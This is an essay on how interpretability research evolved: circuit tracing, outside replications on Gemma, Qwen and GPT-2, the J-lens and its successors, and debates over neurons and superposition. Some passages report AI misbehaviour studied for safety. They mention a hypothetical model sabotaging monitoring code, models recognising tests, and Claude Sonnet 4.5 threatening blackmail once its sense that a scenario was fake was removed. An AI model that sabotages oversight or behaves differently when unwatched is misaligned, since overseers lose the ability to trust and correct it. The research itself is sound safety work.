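The incidents explain well how the team spent its time in 2026, but they explain poorly how the shift began. Lindsey still called them recent in December 2026, when the work on Sonnet 4.5 had already been public for a year. Google DeepMind's team had also argued for this kind of investigation before the incidents. In a companion to its December 2025 post, the team imagined a model that puts a security flaw into important monitoring code, and proposed using interpretability to find out whether the model was scheming or merely confused. The same post recommended work on cheap monitors, on models' awareness of tests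 and on keeping their written reasoning informative. Much of this reappears in Lindsey's list of priorities a year later, so the incidents seem to have strengthened a case that researchers at both companies already found convincing.

The effect of leadership is harder to assess. By April 2026 Jack Lindsey led Anthropic's "psych team", as Brink Lindsey (2026) called it in *AI "psychology," with Jack Lindsey*. The team studies such things as introspection, personas and representations of emotion. Nanda, Engels and colleagues describe Jack Lindsey's approach as taking an interesting behaviour and trying everything on it until the cause becomes clear. That suits the new priorities better than a plan to map a whole model. But Anthropic may have given this work its own team because it was already succeeding, and Lindsey had also been a lead author on circuit tracing. Nor is a new leader necessary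 for such a change, since Nanda led DeepMind's team both when it took up SAEs and when it turned away from them.

### Evidence that both teams had

Results from other groups could have led both teams to change their methods, and Astral Codex Ten describes a loss of confidence across the field in 2024 and 2025. But some of the best-known results came too late to have caused the changes. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reported that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features in an artificial test where those features were known. It appeared in February 2026, after DeepMind's team had announced its change and while Anthropic's was under way. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, published the case against superposition only in October 2026. That case also makes full reverse engineering look more feasible, which would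 be a reason to keep pursuing it.

The earlier criticisms are better candidates, and both teams certainly knew them. Members of both helped to write *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which appeared in January 2025. Two months later, Smith and colleagues referred their readers to its discussion of the weaknesses of SAEs.

In those two months, DeepMind's team decided to do less work on SAEs, while Anthropic's team finished its papers on circuit tracing. Neither shared evidence nor the way the teams published can explain that difference. A more likely explanation is that Anthropic's team was getting more useful results from these tools. When Nanda, Engels and colleagues listed what SAEs had been good for, two of their examples came from work at Anthropic: extracting a model's hidden goal and discovering that a model plans ahead.

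## What outsiders found when they used the released tools

Outsiders could read what attribution graphs had shown in Claude but couldn't rerun the experiments. From 29 May 2025, nine weeks after the circuit tracing papers, they could at least try the method on small open-weight models.

### A library and a website

According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), the release had two parts. One is circuit-tracer, a code library that builds attribution graphs. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote it in Anthropic's fellowship programme, where Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey mentored them. The other is an interface on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the insides of models. Johnny Lin and colleagues at Decode Research run the website.

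At first the tools supported Google's Gemma 2 2B, which has about two billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, which has about one billion. For Gemma, Hanna and Piotrowski used transcoders that Google DeepMind had already trained and released, so they did not have to train their own, which is the step that takes the most compute.

People who don't write code can use the website, where they type a prompt and get a graph a few seconds later. Clicking a feature brings up the texts that activate it most, a label written by a language model, and the other features that feed into it. Users then pin the features that seem to matter and group similar ones, so that several features for Texas become a single "Texas" node. This gives them a hypothesis about how the model reached its answer. To test it, they turn a group up or down in the model and compare the new answer with the old one.

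At first, only the code library supported this last step. Neuronpedia added it in August, and Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, demonstrated it on the sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Gemma answered "Texas" when Lin suppressed the "capital" group, and "Albany", the capital of New York, when Lin suppressed the "Texas" group instead. The second answer was still a state capital, but for the wrong state. Lin called this strong evidence for the hypothesis, though not proof.

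Lin (2025) reported in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* that users had made almost 5,000 graphs by 13 June. The total was a little over 7,000 by early August, so more than two thirds of the graphs date from the first two weeks. This suggests that many people tried the tool once or twice out of curiosity. The number of graphs is a poor measure of how many people were checking the method.

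### Dallas and Michael Jordan in a smaller model

The library's own developers produced the most direct reproduction. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) presented the library, *circuit-tracer*, in November at BlackboxNLP, a refereed workshop on analysing language models. By then it could handle models with up to 14 billion parameters, whereas earlier open-source tools for finding such circuits had stopped at two billion. It could also trace Gemma on Google Colab's free computers.

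The researchers repeated two experiments from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. In the first, Gemma's graph for the Dallas sentence contained "Texas" features, as Claude's had. Gemma gave "Austin" a probability of 44%. They then multiplied the "Texas" features by −4 and set the "California" features to ten times their original strength. "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%, and "Austin" fell to 9%.

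The second experiment tested whether a model represents a concept separately from the language of its output. Given the Spanish for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays", Gemma continued with "baloncesto en la NBA". With the Spanish features reversed, it continued in English with "basket for the Boston Celtics".

Both claims therefore hold in a model from a different company. But the interventions were strong. Multiplying a feature by ten shows that it can control the answer, not that it normally does. The tests also weren't fully independent, because Lindsey and Ameisen, who were lead authors on the two original papers, co-wrote this one too. The examples had already worked on Claude. Peer review didn't change that, probably because the paper was meant to introduce a library, and two working examples are enough for that.

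### A mechanism researchers already knew

The interpretability company Goodfire set a harder test by choosing a task where researchers already had a good idea of how the model worked. In 2023, Hanna and two other researchers had studied how GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where a sensible ending is a number above 11. They found neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones.

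Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested whether circuit tracing would find the same mechanism. Goodfire wrote its own code for building the graphs and trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on 100 million tokens. Its best version reached 59% accuracy at predicting tokens, in line with Anthropic's results. The researchers made a graph for the 1711 sentence and identified the features with the greatest influence on the most likely answers. They then changed the starting year across about 100 versions of the sentence and measured which endings each feature made more likely.

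Some features matched the 2023 account. The most influential one for the answer "18" favoured large numbers and usually activated just before the later years in a list of dates. But it favoured them largely regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 1790. Others were very narrow. One contributed only for starting years from 6 to 14, and another only for 11. One fairly influential feature favoured small numbers, the opposite of what this task requires. Another promoted even numbers after odd ones, and in ordinary text it activated between contrasting words, as in "pros and cons".

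Goodfire concluded that the method can find relevant structure without the laborious experiments of the 2023 study, but gives a less clean picture. That seems fair, though the word "replicating" understates the differences. The 2023 neurons seem to follow a general rule for comparing numbers, while some of the transcoder's features look like entries in a lookup table. Training the transcoder to use few features encourages such specialised features, whether or not GPT-2 works that way. Goodfire also selected its features from a single prompt, and thought that combining many prompts might give a cleaner circuit. Without interventions on the features, the experiment can't show which description is closer to what GPT-2 does.

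Goodfire used a real but very small model to raise the same doubt about faithfulness that Anthropic's team examined in its toy model in August 2025.

### Five organisations compare results

In early August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, Decode Research and EleutherAI published a post on Neuronpedia. Lindsey, Ameisen and 16 co-authors reported that several groups had implemented attribution graphs. EleutherAI, which builds open-source AI, had written its own library, separately from Anthropic's fellows.

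Outside researchers reported that they reproduced many of the original findings. Gemma's graph for Dallas had both the path through "Texas" and the shortcut straight to "Austin", as Claude's did. In Llama 3.2 1B, researchers found features that track where a clause ends. The model uses them on fragments such as "Because the suspect changed the file", where "the file" could end the first clause or begin the next. Altering these features changed how the model continued the sentence.

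Other results were harder to interpret. To find a rhyme for "bent", models seemed to combine features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and even "-es" with features for the rhyme itself. The researchers couldn't tell whether models use several rough rules together or the transcoder had split one rule into pieces. They also acknowledged that the mechanisms found in small models were often less "exciting" than those in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

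In the post, the joint team also tested Ameisen and colleagues' choice of cross-layer transcoders over the simpler kind, which imitates one layer at a time. They compared the designs on GPT-2 with 260 prompts, using a **replacement score**, the share of the influence on an answer that a graph traces back to the prompt instead of to error nodes. Cross-layer transcoders generally scored higher, even when both kinds had about the same number of parameters, and the result held for Llama. But the simpler ones were "not dramatically worse", which is useful to outsiders because they are much easier to train.

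In one attempted improvement, the researchers trained a set of transcoders further so that the model's predictions would change less when transcoders replaced its MLPs. This reduced the divergence between the two sets of predictions from 0.33 to 0.20 by the usual measure, but it did not make the graphs more complete. The replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

In the joint post, Lindsey and colleagues repeated that a graph describes only one prompt and singled out two other limitations. First, transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure. Earlier research had suggested that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using a kind of trigonometry. Attribution graphs for addition instead show lookup features, one for each combination of inputs. Second, error nodes often take up so much of a graph that researchers can't trace the important parts.

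Anthropic's own papers had already discussed many of the method's limits, so outsiders mostly learned how much those limits mattered in practice. The helix is more significant because it is a specific case where graphs miss structure that other methods had found. The joint post may have encouraged the team's October 2025 paper on geometry, but the dates alone aren't enough to establish that.

The method's inventors wrote the post together with the people best qualified to criticise them, which affects how much it counts as scrutiny. A sharply negative conclusion would have needed the inventors' agreement. Lin wrote that Anthropic's researchers had spent significant time helping other groups implement the method properly. That help prevents failures caused by simple mistakes, but it also means that the groups probably shared choices about training and evaluation.

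### Results that depend on Claude

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* contains ten investigations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, including how it plans rhymes and how it avoids inventing facts. Anyone can browse Anthropic's published graphs on Neuronpedia, but nobody outside Anthropic can make a graph for a new Claude prompt, suppress one of Claude's features, or check how the team chose its examples. The reproductions show that Gemma uses an intermediate step in the Dallas example, but they are only indirect evidence about Claude.

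The same goes for the team's estimate that about one prompt in four gives a satisfying graph. An outside group could measure a success rate for an open model by fixing a list of prompts in advance and reporting every result, but neither the joint post nor the circuit-tracer paper does this. Hanna and colleagues noted that nobody had yet used circuits to systematically study refusals, jailbreaks or misleading written reasoning, which were among the subjects that made the original papers interesting.

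According to the joint post, storing the activity of every layer of the one-billion-parameter Llama model for a billion tokens takes more than 130 terabytes. Researchers can reduce the storage needed by processing the data in small batches, but most still lack the resources to train transcoders for a large model.

### The Jacobian lens and why it averages

The team's next widely tested method, the **Jacobian lens** or J-lens, needed far less compute. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced it. The J-lens lists the words that a model's activity at a given layer makes it more likely to say, now or later.

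A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. It records how much each number coming out of a calculation changes when someone slightly changes each number going in. Here the input is h(t), the model's activity at some layer and at position t in the text. The output is h_final(t′), the activity in the last layer at the same position or a later one. The lens for that layer is the average

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

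over pairs of positions and over 1,000 prompts. To read an activity h, researchers multiply it by J and pass the result through the model's own last step, which turns activity into a score for each word in its vocabulary:

lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

In this formula, norm rescales the numbers and W converts them into word scores. The model then puts these scores through the same softmax that SoLU uses.

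Gurnee and colleagues called averaging across prompts "key". On a single prompt, a Jacobian mixes a general readiness to say a word with whatever the model is using the concept for in that prompt. Suppose strengthening the concept of basketball raises the score of "basketball" by 2 in each of three prompts and changes the score of "stadium" by +3, −1 and −2. The average changes are 2 and 0, so only the effect on "basketball" remains.

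An older tool, the **logit lens**, leaves out J and applies the last step directly to earlier layers. That works only if a model represents concepts the same way in every layer, and early layers often differ from the last one. The J-lens corrects for this difference, but it can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output was mostly noise in roughly the first third of Claude's layers.

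In an example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Claude completes a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appears in the lens partway through, although it is in neither the question nor the answer. When researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered "6" instead of "8".

### Tests on Qwen and GPT-2

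This time Anthropic released code and a Neuronpedia demonstration with the paper, and outside checking began even earlier, when the company sent an advance draft to Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and asked him to write a public review. It also published *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, with contributions from the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who had helped develop the theory that the paper's title refers to. As in peer review, experts read the work closely, but Anthropic chose them, and none could stop publication or insist on another experiment.

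In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, reported reproducing the Anthropic paper's findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. They used 25 prompts of 128 tokens each, or 3,200 tokens in total, whereas Goodfire trained its transcoder on 100 million. They gave the paper to a coding agent, which did most of the implementation well. They also tried the method on a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, which took about an hour on eight high-end chips, but they checked that result less carefully.

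On some prompts, Nanda found weaker evidence in Qwen than in Claude that the lens shows separate steps of reasoning. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might think of France and then look up its capital, or it might combine a vague "Frenchness" with the idea of a capital city and reach Paris in one step. If it takes one step, replacing "France" inside the model should work about as well as replacing "Paris". In Claude's middle layers, replacing the country worked much better, which favours two steps. On some of the Qwen prompts, the two replacements worked about equally well. Nanda still thought the two-step account more likely, but the best evidence for it comes from Claude, which only Anthropic can test.

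Outsiders reading the paper could also identify an alternative explanation for its most striking safety result, but they couldn't run the experiment that would rule it out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never resorted to blackmail in a test scenario, and the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" while the model read the prompt. When the researchers removed the corresponding patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Nanda pointed out that this may partly be because the removal changed which words the model could write, since writing that a scenario is fake affects what the model does next.

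Nanda judged the lens clearly useful for suggesting explanations and less so for confirming them. A reader who commented on the review had tested, with criteria fixed in advance, whether the lens could detect when a model followed hints without admitting it. The lens scored 0.746, compared with 0.690 for a method based on word frequencies. The difference was smaller than the margin the reader had set for calling it an improvement.

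*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, by a self-described beginner working on an Intel Mac, compared the J-lens with the logit lens on two small versions of GPT-2. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in the smaller model and at 22 of 23 in the larger one. Using more data and different settings didn't reverse the result.

The code was probably sound, since the writer used Anthropic's release as a reference and confirmed that leaving out J gave exactly the logit lens. The choice of test is more questionable. It mainly measured how well each lens recovered the model's next token, while the J-lens aims at words the model might say at any later point. But the J-lens also did worse than the logit lens at predicting the next five tokens, which is closer to its purpose. The logit lens is unusually strong on GPT-2, and both models are tiny by current standards, so the result is more evidence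 of a limit on where the J-lens works than evidence against the findings on Claude. It is still relevant to anyone planning to teach or test the method on a laptop.

### From the R-lens to the J++ lens

The most productive outside response concerned the noisy early layers. *Verbalizable Representations* treats the late appearance of coherent words as a fact about the model, and compares the middle layers to a workspace that forms only after some initial processing. Another group suspected that the noise came from the method. Researchers calculate a Jacobian by starting at the last layer and working backwards, so errors can build up and should be worst in the earliest layers.

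In *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, posted on the Alignment Forum, the group changed only this backward calculation. It held some quantities fixed, such as the numbers that normalisation steps divide by. It also split the credit evenly between two signals where a layer multiplies them, because the ordinary calculation counts that credit twice. These rules come from an older technique for explaining neural networks and add almost no computation.

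The researchers tested both lenses on prompts with a known hidden concept, such as "Mars" in a question about the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun. They counted how often the concept appeared among the top ten words. The R-lens had no advantage on the smallest models but did better on all the others, and the gain grew with model size, up to DeepSeek-V4-Flash with 284 billion parameters. When the question was about the country where sushi originated, "Japan" appeared at layer 2 with the R-lens instead of layer 14.

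Even if a lens produces a clearer list of words, the model may not use the concepts they name. So the researchers also removed the hidden concept's direction, as each lens defined it, from the models' activity on 30 questions. On nearly all the models, removing the R-lens direction reduced accuracy much more.

They concluded that the early layers do contain concepts a model could put into words, and that the J-lens had failed to show them. Their work therefore corrects a finding as well as providing a better tool, at least for the open models they tested. It may not overturn the workspace account, because many of the words found in early layers name the current token or a close relative, such as "fifth" when the token is "fourth". Anthropic would have to check whether Claude's early layers look the same.

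By October the team had adopted the improvement in its own method. Kola Ayonrinde, another of Anthropic's fellows, and Lindsey built the **J++ lens**, which uses the R-lens's backward calculation. It also deals with a different source of noise, which is that the original lens gives every position in the text equal weight, although some contribute very erratic sensitivities. The J++ lens sorts a layer's activity into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each, and learns how much weight to give them, in practice mostly discarding the bad ones. The result is still one table per layer, so anyone using the old lens can swap in the new one.

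In its October update, Anthropic reported that the J++ lens revealed the steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than either predecessor. The evidence comes from the developers' own tests, though outsiders can repeat them on open models with the released code and lenses.

Less than four months after Anthropic published its paper, an outside improvement had made its way back to Anthropic. This could have happened just as quickly through preprints and forum posts. The method's low cost and the release of working code probably mattered more than the site, since circuit tracing appeared on the same site and testing of it was slower and more collaborative.

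### Who keeps a method going

Shared tools should make it easier for a team to move on from a method, because others can maintain it. Circuit tracing fits this fairly well. According to the joint post in 2025, the team's method for explaining attention had not yet been reproduced on open models. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) reported that by April 2026 a group called OpenMOSS had added attention to the graphs for a small Qwen model. Hanna and a researcher at Meta had extended circuit-tracer to work with Meta's transcoders, and a physical scientist had written a program that looks for recurring patterns in the graphs. Anthropic's team, meanwhile, was about to publish its natural language autoencoders.

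But a community of users can also give a team a reason to keep a method. People have learned this one, trained transcoders for it and written software around file formats that Neuronpedia based on Anthropic's. Much of the work now invested in the method was done by people who have no say in whether the team keeps it. Dropping it abruptly would disappoint them and might make the team look as if it had oversold it.

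There is little sign that attachment to a method held Anthropic's team back. Fellows and outside organisations did much of the maintenance, so the team had few obligations to stay with the method. Neuronpedia doesn't depend on one method either. It accepts graphs made with other tools, and now features the J-lens and natural language autoencoders alongside the circuit tracer. Attachment probably holds outsiders back more, because they may keep improving a method after its inventors have lost interest, without knowing why the inventors did.

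If Anthropic stops making attribution graphs of its own models, outsiders can keep improving the method on Gemma and Qwen, but only Anthropic can find out whether the improved version would have changed its team's conclusions about Claude.

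## Published criticism and how long corrections took

Outsiders who can't rerun an experiment on Claude can still criticize the paper, and Anthropic's team has sometimes asked them to. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., September 2022) was published with comments and replications by outside researchers. Other problems were found by a reader, a hostile reviewer, and someone who had helped make the original mistake and took a second look at it. The delays ranged from less than a day to more than six years.

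### Invited comments and dated edits

The practice of publishing comments with a paper came from Distill. It suited *Toy Models* because the networks in it are tiny, so a commentator could train new ones and check whether their features overlapped in the same way. Such replication can confirm the toy results but can't show whether large networks behave like toy ones, which is the part of the theory now in dispute.

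Anthropic invited comments again in July 2026, for its paper on Claude's global workspace, and Neel Nanda's review was partly critical. But the team decides which papers to invite comments on, whereas a conference sends papers to referees whether or not the authors want criticism.

The team also corrects published work by adding dated notes. Brian Chen and Joshua Batson published a report on a transcoder's most active features, and three days later, on 2 May 2025, they added a note thanking Nanda for telling them about two recent papers on the same subject, one by Sun and colleagues and one by Stolfo and colleagues. The first paper's title, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* ("latent" is another word for an SAE's feature), shows that outsiders had already concluded that such features in SAEs aren't just noise.

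Anthropic's revised text cites and draws on the work of Sun and colleagues, who had trained several SAEs and compared their most active features. As a group, these features covered the same part of the model's activity each time, but individual features often pointed in different directions. Chen and Batson realised that the features they couldn't interpret might make sense only as part of a group.

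Both outside teams had also found that very active features tend to come in opposite pairs. Chen and Batson checked their own features using cosine similarity, which is 1 for features that point the same way, 0 for features at right angles and −1 for exact opposites. Their best candidate pair, one feature for places where a sentence is unlikely to end and another for places where it might, scored only −0.14. They concluded that SAEs and transcoders solve different problems and can arrange their features differently.

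A reader noticed the missing papers within three days, and fixing the omission produced a small new result. A referee might have noticed them too, but much more slowly. The correction was also easy to accept because it didn't threaten any of the team's conclusions.

### Casper's ten predictions

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, made a more serious complaint in May 2024. Casper had written a long series of posts on how interpretability could become useful to engineers, and on 5 May published ten predictions about what Anthropic's next SAE paper would do, with a probability for each. That paper, the study of Claude 3 Sonnet, came out just over two weeks later, and Casper posted an assessment the same day.

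By Casper's count the paper did three of the ten things. Everything that Casper had rated above 50% happened, and nothing rated below 50% did. Casper also gave the paper a score. For each prediction with probability p, it gained 1 − p if it did the thing and lost p if it didn't. The total was −0.74, which Casper offered as a sign that the paper had underperformed. The arithmetic simplifies to:

score = predictions fulfilled − sum of the probabilities = 3 − 3.74 = −0.74

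Casper had expected between three and four of the ten, so three was a small shortfall. The result mostly shows that Casper was good at forecasting what the team would do and hadn't expected much.

Casper accepted that finding and manipulating safety-relevant features was a proof of concept for a useful kind of task. The main complaint was that the researchers had not shown that SAEs could find and remove a harmful behaviour better than existing methods. Casper called many of their examples "streetlight demos", after the joke about a man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because he can see better there. If researchers search through millions of features and then show what the best ones can do, readers learn little about whether the tool would work on a problem that someone else had chosen.

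When a reader pointed to the paper's steering examples as a practical use, Casper described a fairer test. Researchers would choose a list of edits in advance, try to make them with an SAE, and compare the results with those of other editing methods. Casper admitted that the comparison would be awkward because SAEs need so much computation before the first edit, but didn't think this excused leaving it out.

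Some replies defended the team. One argued that knowing whether SAEs work on a large commercial model is valuable in itself, and that independent researchers can run many of the other experiments but not that one. They could train SAEs on open-weight models, but not on Claude. This division of labour is reasonable, provided outsiders get enough access to do their share.

The venture capital firm a16z claimed in a policy memo that recent advances had resolved the "black box" problem, and Casper blamed the way Anthropic presents its work. Readers objected that the error was a16z's. Chris Olah had told the *New York Times* that many challenges remained, and the paper said it was unclear whether its evaluations measured what mattered. Casper called these points basically fair, but still thought broad statements such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" encouraged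 the misunderstanding, and asked the team to write more defensively.

Casper even wondered whether "safety washing", the use of safety language to make a company look good, explained the team's agenda better than practical safety work did. The evidence in the review doesn't establish a motive. A team that sincerely wanted to make models safer could also have put off practical comparisons because it thought the tool wasn't ready.

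Five months after Casper's review, the team published its comparison of SAE features with raw activations for detecting harmful content. This was the type of test Casper had asked for, though it covered only one task. The review may not have influenced the team's decision to publish it. According to Casper, members of the team already knew about this criticism before the Sonnet study, so a lack of feedback hadn't caused the delay. A referee could have required the comparison before publication. DeepMind published less favourable results ten months after the review.

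Casper also complained that the paper ignored earlier research on interpretability illusions, particularly a 2021 paper by Bolukbasi and colleagues, and said that peer review would normally deal with such omissions. In an interpretability illusion, part of a network seems to have one meaning in one collection of texts and a different meaning in another. Eleven months later the team disclosed a clear case in its own work, where the public examples for some features in its graphs were misleading. One feature seemed from its examples to be about making bombs, but it responded more strongly to the username "bombayrocks" than to any of those examples.

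### A divide between research communities

The missing literature is part of a wider split between two research communities, which Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe described in their 2024 essay *Mechanistic?*. Researchers in natural language processing had been studying the insides of language models for years, mainly through refereed conferences and workshops, when a parallel community grew up under the mechanistic label. Saphra and Wiegreffe argued that this split led interpretability researchers to use the word "mechanistic" in very different ways. In the narrowest technical sense, mechanistic work has to make a claim about what causes a model's behaviour, while in a looser sense it only has to look inside the model. People also use the word for a particular cultural movement, and sometimes for the whole of interpretability.

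Anthropic's team belongs to the newer community. The split weakens outside scrutiny because researchers in the older community, who are the most likely to recognise an old problem, may not read the site where it has reappeared. Nanda could correct the note on very active features in three days partly because he follows the same work as the team. A conference would sometimes assign a paper to a referee from the older community, who might be slower and less sympathetic but would know different literature.

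The divide has narrowed a little since then. *Mechanistic?* appeared at BlackboxNLP, a refereed workshop, and a year later Lindsey and Emmanuel Ameisen presented circuit-tracer there with Michael Hanna and others.

### One circuit and a V shape

The longest delay was more than six years, for a claim that predates the site. *Zoom In*, published in March 2020, used a circuit to introduce superposition as an explanation for polysemantic neurons. On 15 October 2026, one of its authors, Nick Cammarata, published an essay arguing that he and Olah had misread that circuit.

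Cammarata and Olah found the circuit in 2019 in the image-recognition network InceptionV1. A car feature in one layer seemed to spread into a set of neurons in the next layer that otherwise detected dogs. They thought the network was storing the car feature in spare capacity so that later neurons could recover it. The circuit showed the feature being written into the dog neurons, but not later neurons reading it back out, which their explanation also required. Cammarata now says that nothing reads that combination of neurons, and that he and Olah saw ordinary generalisation. This was the only such circuit in the paper and the only one he ever saw. As far as he knows, nobody has published a second.

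The better-known neuron for cat faces and car fronts provides separate evidence. Cammarata suggested that it detects a V shape, which can be checked against its responses to other images. The neuron also responds to pool tables, as Hindustan Times reports, but not to a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell. If the network had grouped cats and cars arbitrarily, there would be no reason to expect pool tables in the same group. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a revision to the essay on 30 October clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that they have the V in common.

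Retrained networks provide broader evidence. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. Cammarata trained a version of the same size on the same data, adding architectural improvements that other researchers had since developed to help deep layers learn. He found 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small networks covered broader categories, with one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. The small networks were not full of the odd mixtures expected if networks combine unrelated things in one neuron when they run short of neurons.

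Cammarata's alternative explanation, which he calls **recursive generalisation**, is that a neuron branches into related features during training and can end up responding to things far removed from what it first detected. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well call it an arbitrary mixture. A 2021 paper that Cammarata co-wrote included a version of this idea in a subsection he now describes as forgotten.

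Other researchers had already questioned whether polysemantic neurons imply superposition. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. The simplest uses two neurons and two features. If feature A sets the neurons to (1, 1) and feature B sets them to (1, −1), the first neuron responds to both features, so it is polysemantic. But nothing is in superposition, because there are as many neurons as features and the features are at right angles, so they don't interfere. The post was also an attempt at the short, unpolished format of Anthropic's updates.

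In the basic demonstration in *Toy Models*, Elhage and colleagues made the features independent of each other, so the networks had no similarities to use. Real images and texts contain many similarities, so superposition may be less necessary for real networks than the toy models suggested, even if those networks can use it.

### What counts as one job

Cammarata's claims about language models depend on estimates of how many neurons can be interpreted. In 2023 the team argued for SAEs using a comparison with neurons. In the one-layer model studied in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, which meant that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The same year, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. His audit of Qwen3-32B classed roughly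 90% of neurons as having one main job and about 7% as having two related jobs, with 2–4% not yet understood.

These figures come from different models and different measures, so a direct comparison would be misleading. A closer comparison exists for GPT-2 XL, the model in OpenAI's 2023 project. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata, working with current AI tools, judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons had one main meaning. The model is the same, but the methods and the standard of success had changed. Bricken and colleagues may also have been right about their own model. Cammarata thinks that larger models learn narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise, so neurons should look worst in a very small model.

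The 90% figure is also a percentage of poles, not neurons. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each side is a pole. A neuron with one clear function when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative would count as two clean poles, though many researchers would call it polysemantic.

The result also depends on whether weak activations are counted. When a neuron that detects the *Titanic* is only slightly active, the text may be about other voyages or steam engines. Cammarata says that including more of these weak activations mostly adds related meanings. When he looked closely at small samples and counted only strong activations, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He warns readers not to rely too heavily on any single score.

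IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that Nanda thought the essay defined a single meaning too loosely, and that several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him. This is a serious worry because a determined interpreter can find a common thread in almost anything. In one frontier model, Cammarata found a neuron that fired on "pr", on strings of encoded characters in web addresses, and on some Bengali. When the addresses were decoded, they contained words with "pr" in them. But if every apparent exception prompts a search for a hidden connection, it becomes hard to say what would count as evidence against the theory.

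Other critics thought the essay overstated what readable neurons would achieve. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised an article in *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Hilton's and Cammarata's figures can both be true, just as someone could know the main meaning of nine in ten words in a foreign language and still be unable to follow an argument written in it. Cammarata agreed that some people had taken the essay too far, and said it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

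People outside interpretability received the essay most warmly. *I Can See Everything* quotes OpenAI employees who compared the essay to major moments in the history of science, and an observer who noticed that interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, were calling it fine.

Goodfire, where Cammarata works, published a technical companion 26 days after the essay. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether a short description could predict what a neuron does, which left less room for creative interpretation. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and had AI agents write the descriptions. Given only a description, a second model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In another test, the researchers switched a neuron off and substituted activations that the second model had guessed from the description.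 For strong activations, this undid 73% of the damage that such a substitution could undo. The researchers also wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

Random text is an easy comparison, since a vague description such as "something about boats" would often pass. The other two tests are harder to pass with a vague description, so they are good evidence that the descriptions capture something real about how neurons behave when strongly active.

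Tigges and colleagues also responded to the objection about weak activations. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step, and the model's loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text, rose by only 2.9%. Researchers can probably ignore weak activations for most purposes. But that increase is an average over ordinary text, and weak activations might still matter to someone auditing a model for rare and dangerous behaviour.

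The companion makes more modest claims than the essay. It concedes that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and it sorts a neuron's activity mainly by its role in the network's circuits and secondarily by how similar the activating texts are. This is a sensible way to study a network, but it means that Goodfire partly answered the complaint about loose definitions by changing what it counted.

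### Anthropic researchers return to neurons

The case for neurons had been growing before Cammarata's essay. Arora and colleagues, whose paper was on the 2026 programme of ICML, a refereed conference, had found that neurons were as sparse as SAE features. Earlier comparisons, including one by Ameisen and colleagues, had favoured learned features, but they used MLP outputs, which already mix the contributions of all the neurons in a layer. Measuring the neurons before this mixing removed much of their apparent disadvantage.

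On 23 November 2026, 39 days after the essay, Anthropic published two posts by Lisa Dunlap, one of its researchers, and Jasmine Shone, who did the work in its fellowship programme. The experiments cover several models and methods, so the work probably began before the essay appeared. In the first post, Shone and Dunlap take up three reasons that researchers had given for abandoning neurons:

- **Neurons respond to unrelated inputs.** They often do, but they rarely add unrelated concepts to the model's output at the same time.
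- **Layers may represent concepts differently.** The researchers moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of them.
- **Facts are spread over many neurons.** Researchers do usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to that fact.

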